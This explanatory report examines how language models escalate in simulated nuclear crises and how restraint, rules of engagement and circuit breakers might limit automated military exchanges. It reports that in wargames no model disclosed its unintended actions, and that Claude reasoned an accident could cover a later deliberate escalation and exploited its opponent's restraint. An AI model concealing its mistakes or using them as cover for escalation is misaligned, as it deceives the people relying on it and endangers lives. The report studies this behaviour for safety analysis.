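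Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted each model to consider telling its opponent when an action had been unintended, but no model did so. Claude even reasoned that an accident might provide cover for a later deliberate escalation. Opponents interpreted accidents as aggression, and might not have believed an admission if a model had made one.

### A restrained player that lost

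Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. It lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, three of them to Claude. Claude wrote in its reasoning that GPT-5.2 undermined its own threats by repeatedly de-escalating. Claude's own actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced.

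GPT-5.2 stayed restrained for all 40 turns when it played a copy of itself. Neither side went beyond a nuclear warning, and the losing side finished less than half a point behind. The result was a stable stand-off, but the same restraint led to defeat against an aggressive opponent.

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 was far less restrained. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, compared with one of six without (counting both sides of the game against itself). On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and it chose a tactical strike. Gemini had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2. In both games that ended with an accidental all-out attack by GPT-5.2, Gemini had just forecast a milder move.

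Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' content, because the games with deadlines also had higher stakes, such as an expected nuclear attack, the overthrow of the government or a prize that only one side could win.

### Asking the same question five times

A newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of alarming language separately. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model advised a nuclear-armed country and chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked each of eight models, including GPT-5.2, every version of every question five times, with the options in random order.

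Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, but nuclear threats made up 8–22%, depending on the model. When the question also said that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and use rose by only 4.2 percentage points. DeepSeek's rose the most, by 8.3 points. Alarming language alone therefore seems unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's transformation in Payne's games, though a single question with no opponent may not put a model under the same pressure as a long contest.

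The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model chooses a nuclear option one time in five for a given question, an official who asks it five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of seeing that advice at least once. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could therefore repeat the question until the model gave it.

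Consistency does not guarantee restraint either. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. By contrast, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, an earlier test with older models, found more escalatory advice for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. The newer figures count only nuclear options, which may explain some of the difference between the two results. Jensen and colleagues caution that differences between countries are not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Of the answers advising China that they reviewed by hand, a quarter mentioned its policy of never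 using nuclear weapons first.

The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether officials would make nuclear threats more or less often than the models did.

### Prompts and temperature

Users can reduce escalation by changing a model's instructions or settings, at least in one small model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used Mistral-7B to repeat the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' study. They expected this model to escalate readily because it had little safety training. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran ten simulations for each version.

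| Version | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 |
| Added a 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 |
| Asked the model to plan how to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 |
| Asked the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 |
| Original instructions, temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Original instructions, temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |

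Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it makes unlikely outputs rarer. When extreme choices are among those unlikely outputs, this can greatly reduce the average score, since one nuclear attack scores 60. But if a model's most likely answer is already to escalate, a lower temperature will make it escalate more reliably.

The de-escalation prompt worked best. With it, the countries took no nuclear actions, compared with an average of 0.08 each per simulation under the original instructions, or about six in total across eight countries and ten simulations. The average daily escalation score still rose over the 14 days, but it ended at 6.5 rather than the 11.1 reached under the original instructions.

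Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are too narrow to support that. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. Every country also received the same prompt, so all eight became more restrained together. GPT-5.2's losses to Claude suggest that a country might do much worse if it were the only one using the prompt. Researchers could test this by giving the prompt to one country and leaving the other seven unchanged.

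### Where the escalation comes from

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Payne emphasises differences between the models. In the same scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 and its copy never went beyond a warning in 40 turns. He suggests that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which time pressure could overcome, but he cannot confirm this without details of its training.

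Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the behaviour to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where they don't enter the training data. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, also suspects the training data. The Decoder quotes her as saying that AI seems to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and that "we don’t really know why that is".

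The 2024 result fits this explanation, since GPT-4-Base, the model without RLHF, escalated most. But training text alone cannot easily explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained in some games and so aggressive in others.

A third explanation is that the design of the games causes the escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The crisis included nuclear demonstrations but ended without war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

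Although they ran each version only a few times, the results suggest that the 95% rate of nuclear use does not apply to their game. If it did, two games in a row without nuclear use would happen only once in 400 attempts. But their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and its moves, as the table shows, and they do not claim to know which difference mattered.

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
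|---|---|---|
| Players describe their moves freely | League and Dawson's first two versions: no nuclear attacks | Their third version: nuclear attacks |
| Players choose from a menu | Neither study tried this | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |

Other evidence suggests that menus have some effect on models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options did not allow. Across all the topics, however, for 70% of the models' own proposals, at least one of two reviewers matched the proposal to the answer that the same model usually chose from the menu. Of the other 12 proposals, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful.

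Both this study and Payne's tested GPT-5.2, so differences between their results are hard to attribute to the model alone. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to single questions, but its most extreme action was a nuclear strike in at least four of the eight games with a deadline. A longer game gives the model more chances to choose a strike. Games with a deadline lasted 11 turns on average. If the chance of a strike were 2% in each turn, a game of that length would have a 20% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98^11), which would mean one or two games in eight. Accidents may account for some of the remaining difference, and the design of the games probably does too. But the design cannot be the whole explanation, because the models played the same scenarios very differently.

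League and Dawson propose an experiment to test their explanation. Researchers would use one version of one model in one scenario, and vary whether the players set their own goals and whether they choose from a menu. With 100 games of each of the four combinations, a difference between nuclear use in 20% of games and in 40% would be easy to distinguish from chance. If nuclear use were common only when the game set the goal, with or without a menu, the goal would be the main cause. If it were common only with menus, the menu would be the main cause. If it were equally common in all four combinations, the model or the scenario would be a more likely cause.

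The experiment should also vary the scoring, since a model may escalate only because the rules reward it. Researchers could separate the effect of training text from that of RLHF by running the same games with one model before and after RLHF.

### From advice to decisions

A model that recommends escalation is dangerous only if people follow its advice or let it act for them. Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI players show how models behave but reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, also describes such abstract games as a limited guide to real escalation. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect of AI advice on human decisions for future research.

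The closest evidence comes from a different task. An abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. The researchers found strong evidence that participants distrusted the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the recommendations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

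This seems to conflict with the Patriot crews' excessive trust in their system, but those crews had to react quickly to what looked like an attack on themselves. An official given a model's advice in a crisis could be trusting or sceptical, depending on how much time there was and whether the advice was to attack or to wait. If people are most sceptical when many civilians could die, they may reject a recommendation to use nuclear weapons but accept a smaller step, such as a nuclear threat, which the models recommended far more often.

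## Whether one side's restraint can stop a spiral

Officials who reject advice to escalate may still face a rival that keeps firing. Their restraint can end the exchange in two ways. The rival's system may have less to respond to, which works even if nobody on the other side notices the restraint. Or the rival's leaders may come to believe they are safer than they thought. This second way requires someone to interpret the restraint correctly and have time to act on it.

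### Giving the other system less to answer

An exchange of automatic replies dies out if its loop gain, the product of the two sides' response ratios, is below 1. If the South's ratio is 1.5, the North can end the exchange alone by keeping its own ratio below 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

A ratio just under the limit still allows a lot of damage. The table assumes the South begins with an attack of size 1.

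| North's response ratio | Loop gain | Round trips until the South's attacks shrink to a tenth | Total of all the South's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | Never | No limit |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 22 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Restraint also works much better when it starts early. If the North replies in full for five round trips before cutting its ratio to 0.3, the South's attacks will already have grown 7.6-fold. From then on they total 13.8, compared with 1.8 if the North had used the lower ratio from the start.

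This method assumes that the South is reacting to the North. Suppose instead that the South wants an island and fires ten shots a round to get it, plus 1.5 for every shot it receives. If the North fires 0.6 shots for every shot it receives, the South's fire settles at 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 shots a round. If the North stops replying, the South's fire falls only to ten shots a round.

Partial restraint also fails against a system that responds at full force to any trigger. If the South launches 20 missiles whenever it is attacked, the North can't reduce that response by cutting its own attack from ten missiles to one. Only a complete halt could help, and even that may fail if the South's system also reacts to armed aircraft nearby. The North's drone over the strait stopped shooting but stayed in range, and the South's drone fired again.

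Restraint also cannot affect weapons already on their way. A missile in flight or a drone without an antenna will arrive whatever the North does next.

### Osgood's graduated steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to change a rival's beliefs without waiting for a treaty. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, and described it as an arms race in reverse. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon, quotes his rules. In the strait, the North could apply them like this:

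1. It chooses a first step that it can afford even if the South does nothing in return, such as keeping its drones 5 kilometres from the boundary for 30 days.
2. It announces the step before taking it, presents it as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites the South to reciprocate in some way.
3. It carries out the step as announced and keeps making such offers for a considerable time, even if the South doesn't respond at once or trouble breaks out elsewhere.
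4. If the South reciprocates, the North takes a riskier step, such as withdrawing 15 kilometres. If not, it tries another small step in a different field, such as fishing rights or trade.

Osgood also wanted the subject and timing of each initiative to be a surprise. He warned that allies and enemies would soon recognize an insincere initiative.

A government that matches every new missile its rival builds will not necessarily scrap one of its own whenever its rival does. Its response ratio may be high for threats and close to zero for concessions. So even if arms races begin without an agreement, as supporters of restraint could point out, one side's restraint may not reverse them. The essay *Unilateral Initiatives* quotes the argument that the Cold War arms race was itself a series of unilateral steps.

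### When a concession is believable

A suspicious rival may see any concession as a trick. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled when a concession should convince such a rival, and he applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War. In the model, a trustworthy side prefers mutual restraint to exploiting its rival, while an untrustworthy side prefers exploitation. A concession is convincing if a trustworthy side would accept the sacrifice it requires but an untrustworthy side would not.

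Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a two-round version of the model. Their payoffs, in thirds of a dollar, were as follows:

| Outcome for one side | If it is trustworthy | If it is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 2 | 3 |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | 0 | 0 |

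The first round has the same payoffs, multiplied by its stakes, s. Each side knows its own type and believes the other is trustworthy with probability t. The concession is to cooperate in the first round. Suppose a rival would take this as proof of good intentions.

Conceding costs an untrustworthy side s points in the first round whatever its rival does. If the rival is trustworthy, the deception then earns 3 points in the second round instead of 1. The expected gain is 2t, so an untrustworthy side will refuse to concede if

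s > 2t.

A trustworthy side gains s points in the first round by conceding to another trustworthy side, but loses s points if its rival exploits it. It also gains 2 points in the second round if its rival is trustworthy. It will therefore concede if

t(s + 2) > (1 − t)s, which means s < 2t/(1 − 2t) when t is below one half.

If each side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy, only a trustworthy side would make the concession when the stakes are between 0.67 and 2. At lower stakes, an untrustworthy side would make it too, and at higher stakes, a trustworthy side would find it too risky.

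Kydd argued that suitable stakes exist however little the two sides trust each other. This is true in the model, but with these payoffs the range of suitable stakes becomes very narrow as trust falls. At t = 10%, the stakes have to be between 0.20 and 0.25, a range that a real government could hardly calculate. Osgood's advice to start small needs a lower limit, because the other side learns almost nothing from a first step that is too small.

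Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for money. Trustworthy players made less than 60% of the first-round concessions at the lowest stakes (s = 0.2) but nearly 85% at the highest (s = 2). Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the second round most often at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts.

But initial distrust did much more harm than it should have. When players knew that only one in three of them was trustworthy, 60–80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. These players knew the exact odds and payoffs, which rival governments do not.

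The two ways restraint can work may also conflict. *Trust, cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which reliably rewarding cooperation gives hostile states a reason to cooperate, so cooperation reveals less about whether a state is hostile. If the North's drones always hold fire when the South's do, the South has a good reason to hold fire whatever it is planning. The shooting stops, but the North's leaders learn little about the South's intentions.

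### GRIT in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested GRIT by having people play against a preset opponent. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, Lindskold (1979) had 96 participants play three blocks of trials. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first block. In the second, it either continued as before or announced a conciliatory strategy and carried it out, with some retaliation. In the third, it cooperated every time.

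In an experiment published in 1981, some participants received a note from their opponent after ten trials, promising to cooperate if they did. Others received a GRIT-style note in which the opponent made no such condition and said they would cooperate because both players needed to do so to score well. Participants who received either note cooperated more than those who received none, but the unconditional note worked better, particularly once the opponent cooperated every time and was easiest to exploit.

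In another experiment, participants penalised an opponent, which then retaliated to varying degrees or not at all before making a series of honest promises to cooperate. An opponent that had not retaliated was not significantly less persuasive than one that had retaliated in kind. This is some evidence against the common fear that people will ignore a conciliatory offer from anyone who did not hit back.

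In all these games, the person who read the message also chose the next move, within a single session and with only points at stake. A message between governments has to pass through translators, intelligence staff and advisers, and the people who interpret it may not control the weapons.

### Kennedy's initiative of 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. According to Russia Matters, the two governments agreed on a hotline less than ten days after the speech and, within a month and a half, completed a treaty banning atmospheric tests. Both sides then announced modest troop withdrawals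 in central Europe and cuts in military spending and the production of material for nuclear weapons.

Khrushchev had help interpreting the gesture, because Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, had been carrying messages between the two leaders. According to American University's *Norman Cousins JFK's historic peace speech*, Cousins told Kennedy in April that Khrushchev was frustrated by Kennedy's lukewarm response so far, and suggested the speech. Kennedy therefore had reason to think Khrushchev would welcome the offer.

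This weakens the episode as evidence that a concession can change a hostile leader's mind. The episode was also not a planned test of GRIT. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech and that he himself had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards. Many of the gestures mattered more psychologically than militarily, and the treaty still allowed both countries to test weapons underground.

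The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called the episode the Kennedy experiment, argued that it stalled that autumn partly because of its success. The Soviet Union had begun to make offers of its own, and Washington had to match them or damage the improved relations. West Germany was also objecting, and an election year was approaching. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* argues that Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Johnson.

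### The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991

President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991 that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield. It would also remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev largely reciprocated eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed the Soviet pledge for Russia the following January. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

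Estimates of the total reduction vary because the pledges gave no starting figures. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, says the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, by Sokov and Potter, puts the reduction at 25,000 or more. Both sources say the cuts were deeper than any treaty had achieved.

A small group of Soviet defence and foreign ministry officials interpreted Bush's offer and prepared the reply. They needed little persuading, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of its tactical weapons. As in 1963, the gesture gave the other side an opportunity to do what it already had reason to do.

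The lack of a negotiated text led to misunderstandings. The United States had promised to move some warheads to "central storage", which it took to mean places far from the bases where ships or aircraft could collect them. Russia took the term to mean any site run by the responsible department of its defence ministry, including many on those bases. Neither side could inspect the other's reductions. In 2004 Russia called its pledges a goodwill gesture that no longer bound it, but in 2018 it described them as still fully relevant.

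A later attempt was less successful. In 2013 President Obama proposed that Russia and the United States jointly declare that they would cut an existing treaty's limit on warheads by about a third. Sokov and Potter write that his proposal drew partly on the 1991 example, but Moscow refused to go lower unless the two sides also dealt with missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Obama was proposing joint action, not a unilateral step, but the episode is a reminder that the most famous initiatives are the ones that worked.

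Even these successes were far too slow for an exchange between machines. If each round trip takes four seconds, five days is enough time for 108,000 of them. GRIT could make governments less likely to place hostile drones close together, or help them calm down after a clash. During the clash, the North can only give the South's system less to respond to, unless it can reach someone in the South who can stop the firing.

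### The case against holding back

A hostile rival may treat restraint as permission to continue, much as Claude exploited GPT-5.2's repeated de-escalation in simulated nuclear crises. Restraint can also tempt a rival to attack when it otherwise would not have. Suppose the South would gain 20 points from an attack and lose 50 if the North retaliated. The South is deterred if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20/50 = 40%. If the North's restraint lowers the South's estimate from 60% to 30%, an attack becomes worthwhile.

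Reassurance may do harm if it begins too late. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models two groups that remember their last encounter imperfectly and can send costly peaceful messages. These messages can prevent an unnecessary war, but once violence has begun they can entrench a stalemate.

Restraint can also go unseen, as it did in the encounter over the strait.

### Holding back without giving way

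A side that holds back from counterattacking can still defend itself. If interception cuts the South's expected gain from 20 points to 10, any chance of retaliation above 20% deters the South from attacking. The North can then lower the chance of retaliation to 30% without making an attack worthwhile for the South. But the South would have to know that the defence works, and interceptors are often scarce.

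One side can also slow an exchange by delaying its counterattacks, even if the other side refuses to slow down. If the North waits ten minutes before each counterattack, a round trip takes at least ten minutes, however quickly the South's software responds. That gives a supervisor who needs one minute plenty of time to intervene. The delay does not reduce the loop gain, so the exchange will still grow if the gain is above 1 and nobody intervenes.

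The North can also announce a response it is keeping in reserve, such as a strike on the South's launchers if the firing continues past a stated point. The South can then see that the North is holding back by choice, and has a reason to stop.

Visible movements, such as leaving the area, help for the same reason. Sokov and Potter suggest that Russia and NATO could make parallel pledges to keep the transponders of their military aircraft switched on over the Baltic and Black Seas. This would make the aircraft easier to track but less likely to be misidentified.

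### One restrained side and three opponents

Suppose the North launches two missiles at the South by mistake at minute 0. All missiles take one minute to arrive. The North has 30 interceptors. It fires one at each incoming missile and stops 80% of the missiles. It announces its mistake at minute 1 and does not counterattack, but it keeps a strike on the South's launchers in reserve, to be used only if the South is still firing when the North's interceptors run out.

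The South could be any of three opponents. A reciprocating system has a response ratio of 1.5. A fixed retaliator answers any attack with ten missiles a minute for three minutes. If the South is a determined attacker, it already wanted a war, uses the mistake as an excuse to start one, and fires ten missiles a minute until something stops it.

| Minute | Reciprocating system | Fixed retaliator | Determined attacker |
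|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fires 3 | Fires 10 | Fires 10 |
| 2 | Has nothing more to answer | Fires 10 | Fires 10 |
| 3 | Quiet | Fires 10 | Fires 10 |
| 4 | Quiet | Has finished its programme | Fires 10; the North runs out of interceptors and launches its reserve strike |
| 5 | Quiet | Quiet | Its last 10 missiles all hit; the North's strike destroys its launchers |
| Expected hits on the North | 0.6 | 6 | 16 |

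Restraint works best against the reciprocating system. If the North had answered missile for missile, this opponent would have fired about 40 missiles by minute 9 instead of three. Against the fixed retaliator, restraint avoids triggering a second response but does not shorten the first. The announcement could help here too. If a Southern officer took 90 seconds to understand it and could then override the system, the South would not fire its last ten missiles, and the North could expect two fewer hits.

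Restraint exposes the North to many more hits from the determined attacker. Suppose a reserve strike launched at minute 1 would have destroyed all the launchers at minute 2. If the North had launched it, the North would have suffered two hits instead of 16. But the determined attacker behaves exactly like the fixed retaliator until minute 4, so the North would have had to choose without knowing which one it faced.

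Suppose the North has ruled out the possibility that it faces the reciprocating system, and that attacking an opponent that was about to stop would start a war as harmful to the North as 100 hits. If q is the chance that the South is a determined attacker, the North can expect to take 6(1 − q) + 16q hits if it waits, and the equivalent of 2 + 100(1 − q) hits if it strikes at minute 1. Waiting is better as long as q is below about 87%.

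More interceptors would make waiting safer. With ten more and the same strike at minute 4, the North would expect 8 hits from the determined attacker instead of 16. The calculation also assumes that the reserve strike survives until the North needs it. If the first few hits could destroy it, the North could lose its only means of stopping a determined attacker, so it would have a strong incentive to strike at minute 1.

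## Rules of engagement for autonomous systems

The North can hold a strike in reserve until its interceptors run out only if someone has written that rule into its orders before the first missile is launched. Such orders are called rules of engagement, and human soldiers interpret them as events unfold. A weapon that classifies objects and follows instructions can't interpret them, so its owner has to decide beforehand which parts of the rules to turn into software.

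### How the rules work for people

The standing rules of the American armed forces allow a unit to defend itself against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean "immediate". When time permits, the unit should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw, and any force it uses must be necessary and proportionate. Senior commanders reserve some measures for themselves. For example, a captain can shoot down an incoming missile without permission but may need a minister's approval to hit the launcher on foreign soil.

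Reserved authority is the easiest of these ideas to program, because software can block fire on anything outside a list of targets or a boundary on a map. Recognizing a hostile act is harder to program, because sensors can detect a missile, but the system also has to establish who fired it and at whom.

Hostile intent is the hardest part of the rules to program, because crews infer it from a mixture of range, course, radar emissions, unanswered radio calls and what happened earlier that day. A programmer could replace this judgment with a fixed rule, such as treating any armed aircraft as hostile if it comes within two kilometres with its targeting radar on. But an ordinary patrol might meet those conditions by chance, and an attacker who learned of the rule would leave the radar off until the last second.

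People also miss hostile intent, or see it where there is none. In May 1987 the American frigate USS Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, which hit it with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The navy then encouraged captains in the Gulf to act sooner on signs of hostile intent. The following year, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

### Should a drone defend itself?

A crew's right of self-defence protects lives, and a drone has none aboard. Suppose, with invented values, that losing a drone costs 1 and wrongly firing on an aircraft that meant no harm costs 50. If p is the chance that an attack is real, firing to save the drone is worthwhile when

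p × 1 > (1 − p) × 50, which means p > 50/51, or about 98%.

If the target is instead a ship whose loss would count as 200, the threshold is 50/250, or 20%. An alarm that is real 91% of the time, like those of the wartime detector described earlier, would therefore justify the ship's crew in firing but not the drone.

In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an unarmed American underwater glider in the South China Sea. Washington protested, and China returned the glider five days later. If the glider had been able to defend itself, it might have killed sailors to protect an instrument worth about $150,000.

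The case for arming drones to defend themselves is stronger when people depend on those drones. An uncrewed ship that gives a carrier early warning of missiles is worth far more than its price. Drones that never resist also invite attack and capture. A reasonable compromise is to let a drone dodge, jam and intercept incoming weapons but not fire at whoever launched them.

American policy is looser than that. The main text, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Human-supervised systems that protect bases and crewed vehicles are exempt from this approval, but only for intercepting urgent or massed attacks. A similar exemption for systems that protect uncrewed vehicles covers "defending" them, without mentioning interception. Both exemptions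 apply only when the targets are equipment. Neither gives a drone permission to fire, since its users must still follow the rules of engagement.

### What published policies require

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon has never clarified what "appropriate levels" means. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* takes the standard to mean that people must be able to understand a system, intervene in its operation, and override it. This reading is sensible, but the directive permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, and operators can't override an action they don't have time to notice.

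The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, or else to break off or seek input from its operator. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and try the weapon against an adversary that adapts. A substantial change in the software, the targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, so it would not cover an automated counterattack on a computer network.

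President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to Шподарева, the Washington Post reported that no new version had appeared by the end of September.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a Pentagon memo in January had "apparently" removed the human-judgment requirement. This is doubtful, because the president was still ordering an update to the directive in June. The same month, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would require the Pentagon to ensure human judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes this requirement as already established in the directive.

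The Pentagon appears to be moving toward greater autonomy, though the details are less clear. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 that anticipates a move from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. In response, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach initial capability by October 2027.

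JSP 936, a 2024 British defence ministry policy, sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this with an earlier British document that refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies how much time a supervisor must have or how many shots a machine may fire.

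A policy on approving weapons shouldn't be expected to contain those numbers either, because reviewers decide only whether a weapon is fit to enter service. Commanders decide through their orders what it may do on a particular day. For example, a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 speeds up safety and legal reviews of counter-drone weapons but leaves the rules for using them unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. More of these weapons may therefore reach units sooner, and commanders' orders would then have to cover more of them.

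### Limits that software can carry out

The most useful limit is to let software intercept but require a person to approve any counterattack. The automatic response ratio is then close to zero, and each round of retaliation takes as long as a human decision. But the enemy can keep firing during the wait. If it fires ten missiles a minute and approval takes two minutes, 20 more missiles arrive, and a defence that stops 80% of them lets four through.

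Limits on area, time and target prevent the fighting from widening. If a loitering munition shuts itself down after 30 minutes, a ceasefire will take full effect within half an hour even if nobody can recall the munition. But an enemy can exploit a fixed boundary by firing from just beyond it. Faked satellite-navigation signals can also make a weapon miscalculate which side of the boundary it is on.

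Capping the size of each reply stops an exchange from growing beyond the cap, though it may continue at that level. The cap has to cover the whole force, because 100 drones limited to one shot each can still answer with 100 shots. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the American definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that assigns targets to many drones, and that software would be the natural place to enforce a common cap. But an enemy who knows the cap can launch a larger attack than it allows the defender to answer.

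A mandatory pause suspends automatic counterattacks for a set time so people can find out what happened. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) describes a proposal for a "black box" that records why a weapon acted as it did. Leys doubts that a report would help much once a malfunction has led to conflict. But during a pause, a supervisor could use the record to discover that the first shot was a mistake while the fight was still small.

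Requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm an attack reduces false alarms, so fewer exchanges begin. It does not slow an exchange that starts with a real attack. The requirement also makes the system miss more attacks. If each sensor independently detects 90% of attacks, only 81% are detected by both, and an enemy can prevent a reply by blinding just one sensor.

The last limit concerns lost communications. A commander's permission to counterattack could expire after ten minutes unless someone renews it. The enemy could then prevent counterattacks by jamming the link, so a force that expects heavy jamming will be tempted to do without this limit. The safe default when the link is lost also depends on the weapon. A loitering munition might land in an empty area, but a ship's gun should keep intercepting missiles.

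### Trading halts as circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a preset rule that halts automated action when a limit is reached. American stock exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two halts do not apply late in the afternoon. Since the flash crash of 2010, exchanges have also paused trading in individual shares for five minutes when prices move too far too quickly. Before trading resumes, they collect orders and calculate a price at which buyers and sellers can trade.

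The evidence that trading halts calm markets is mixed. The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group later concluded that it had calmed the market without doing harm. The group was not neutral, because it included the exchanges that operate the system. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts in individual shares with similar periods when trading had continued. Prices were 50–115% more volatile on the first full trading day after a halt than after the comparison periods. Halts often coincide with important news, which is difficult to match exactly, but the result is still a reason not to assume that any pause will calm people down.

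A badly chosen limit can even hasten the event it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices fell 5% and trading stopped. Within minutes of reopening, the market was down 7% and closed. Regulators suspended the system that evening, in its first week. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues model this "magnet effect" in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), where prices become much more volatile as they approach the limit, making a halt more likely. A military limit could have the same flaw if commanders hurried to use automatic fire before the limit disabled it.

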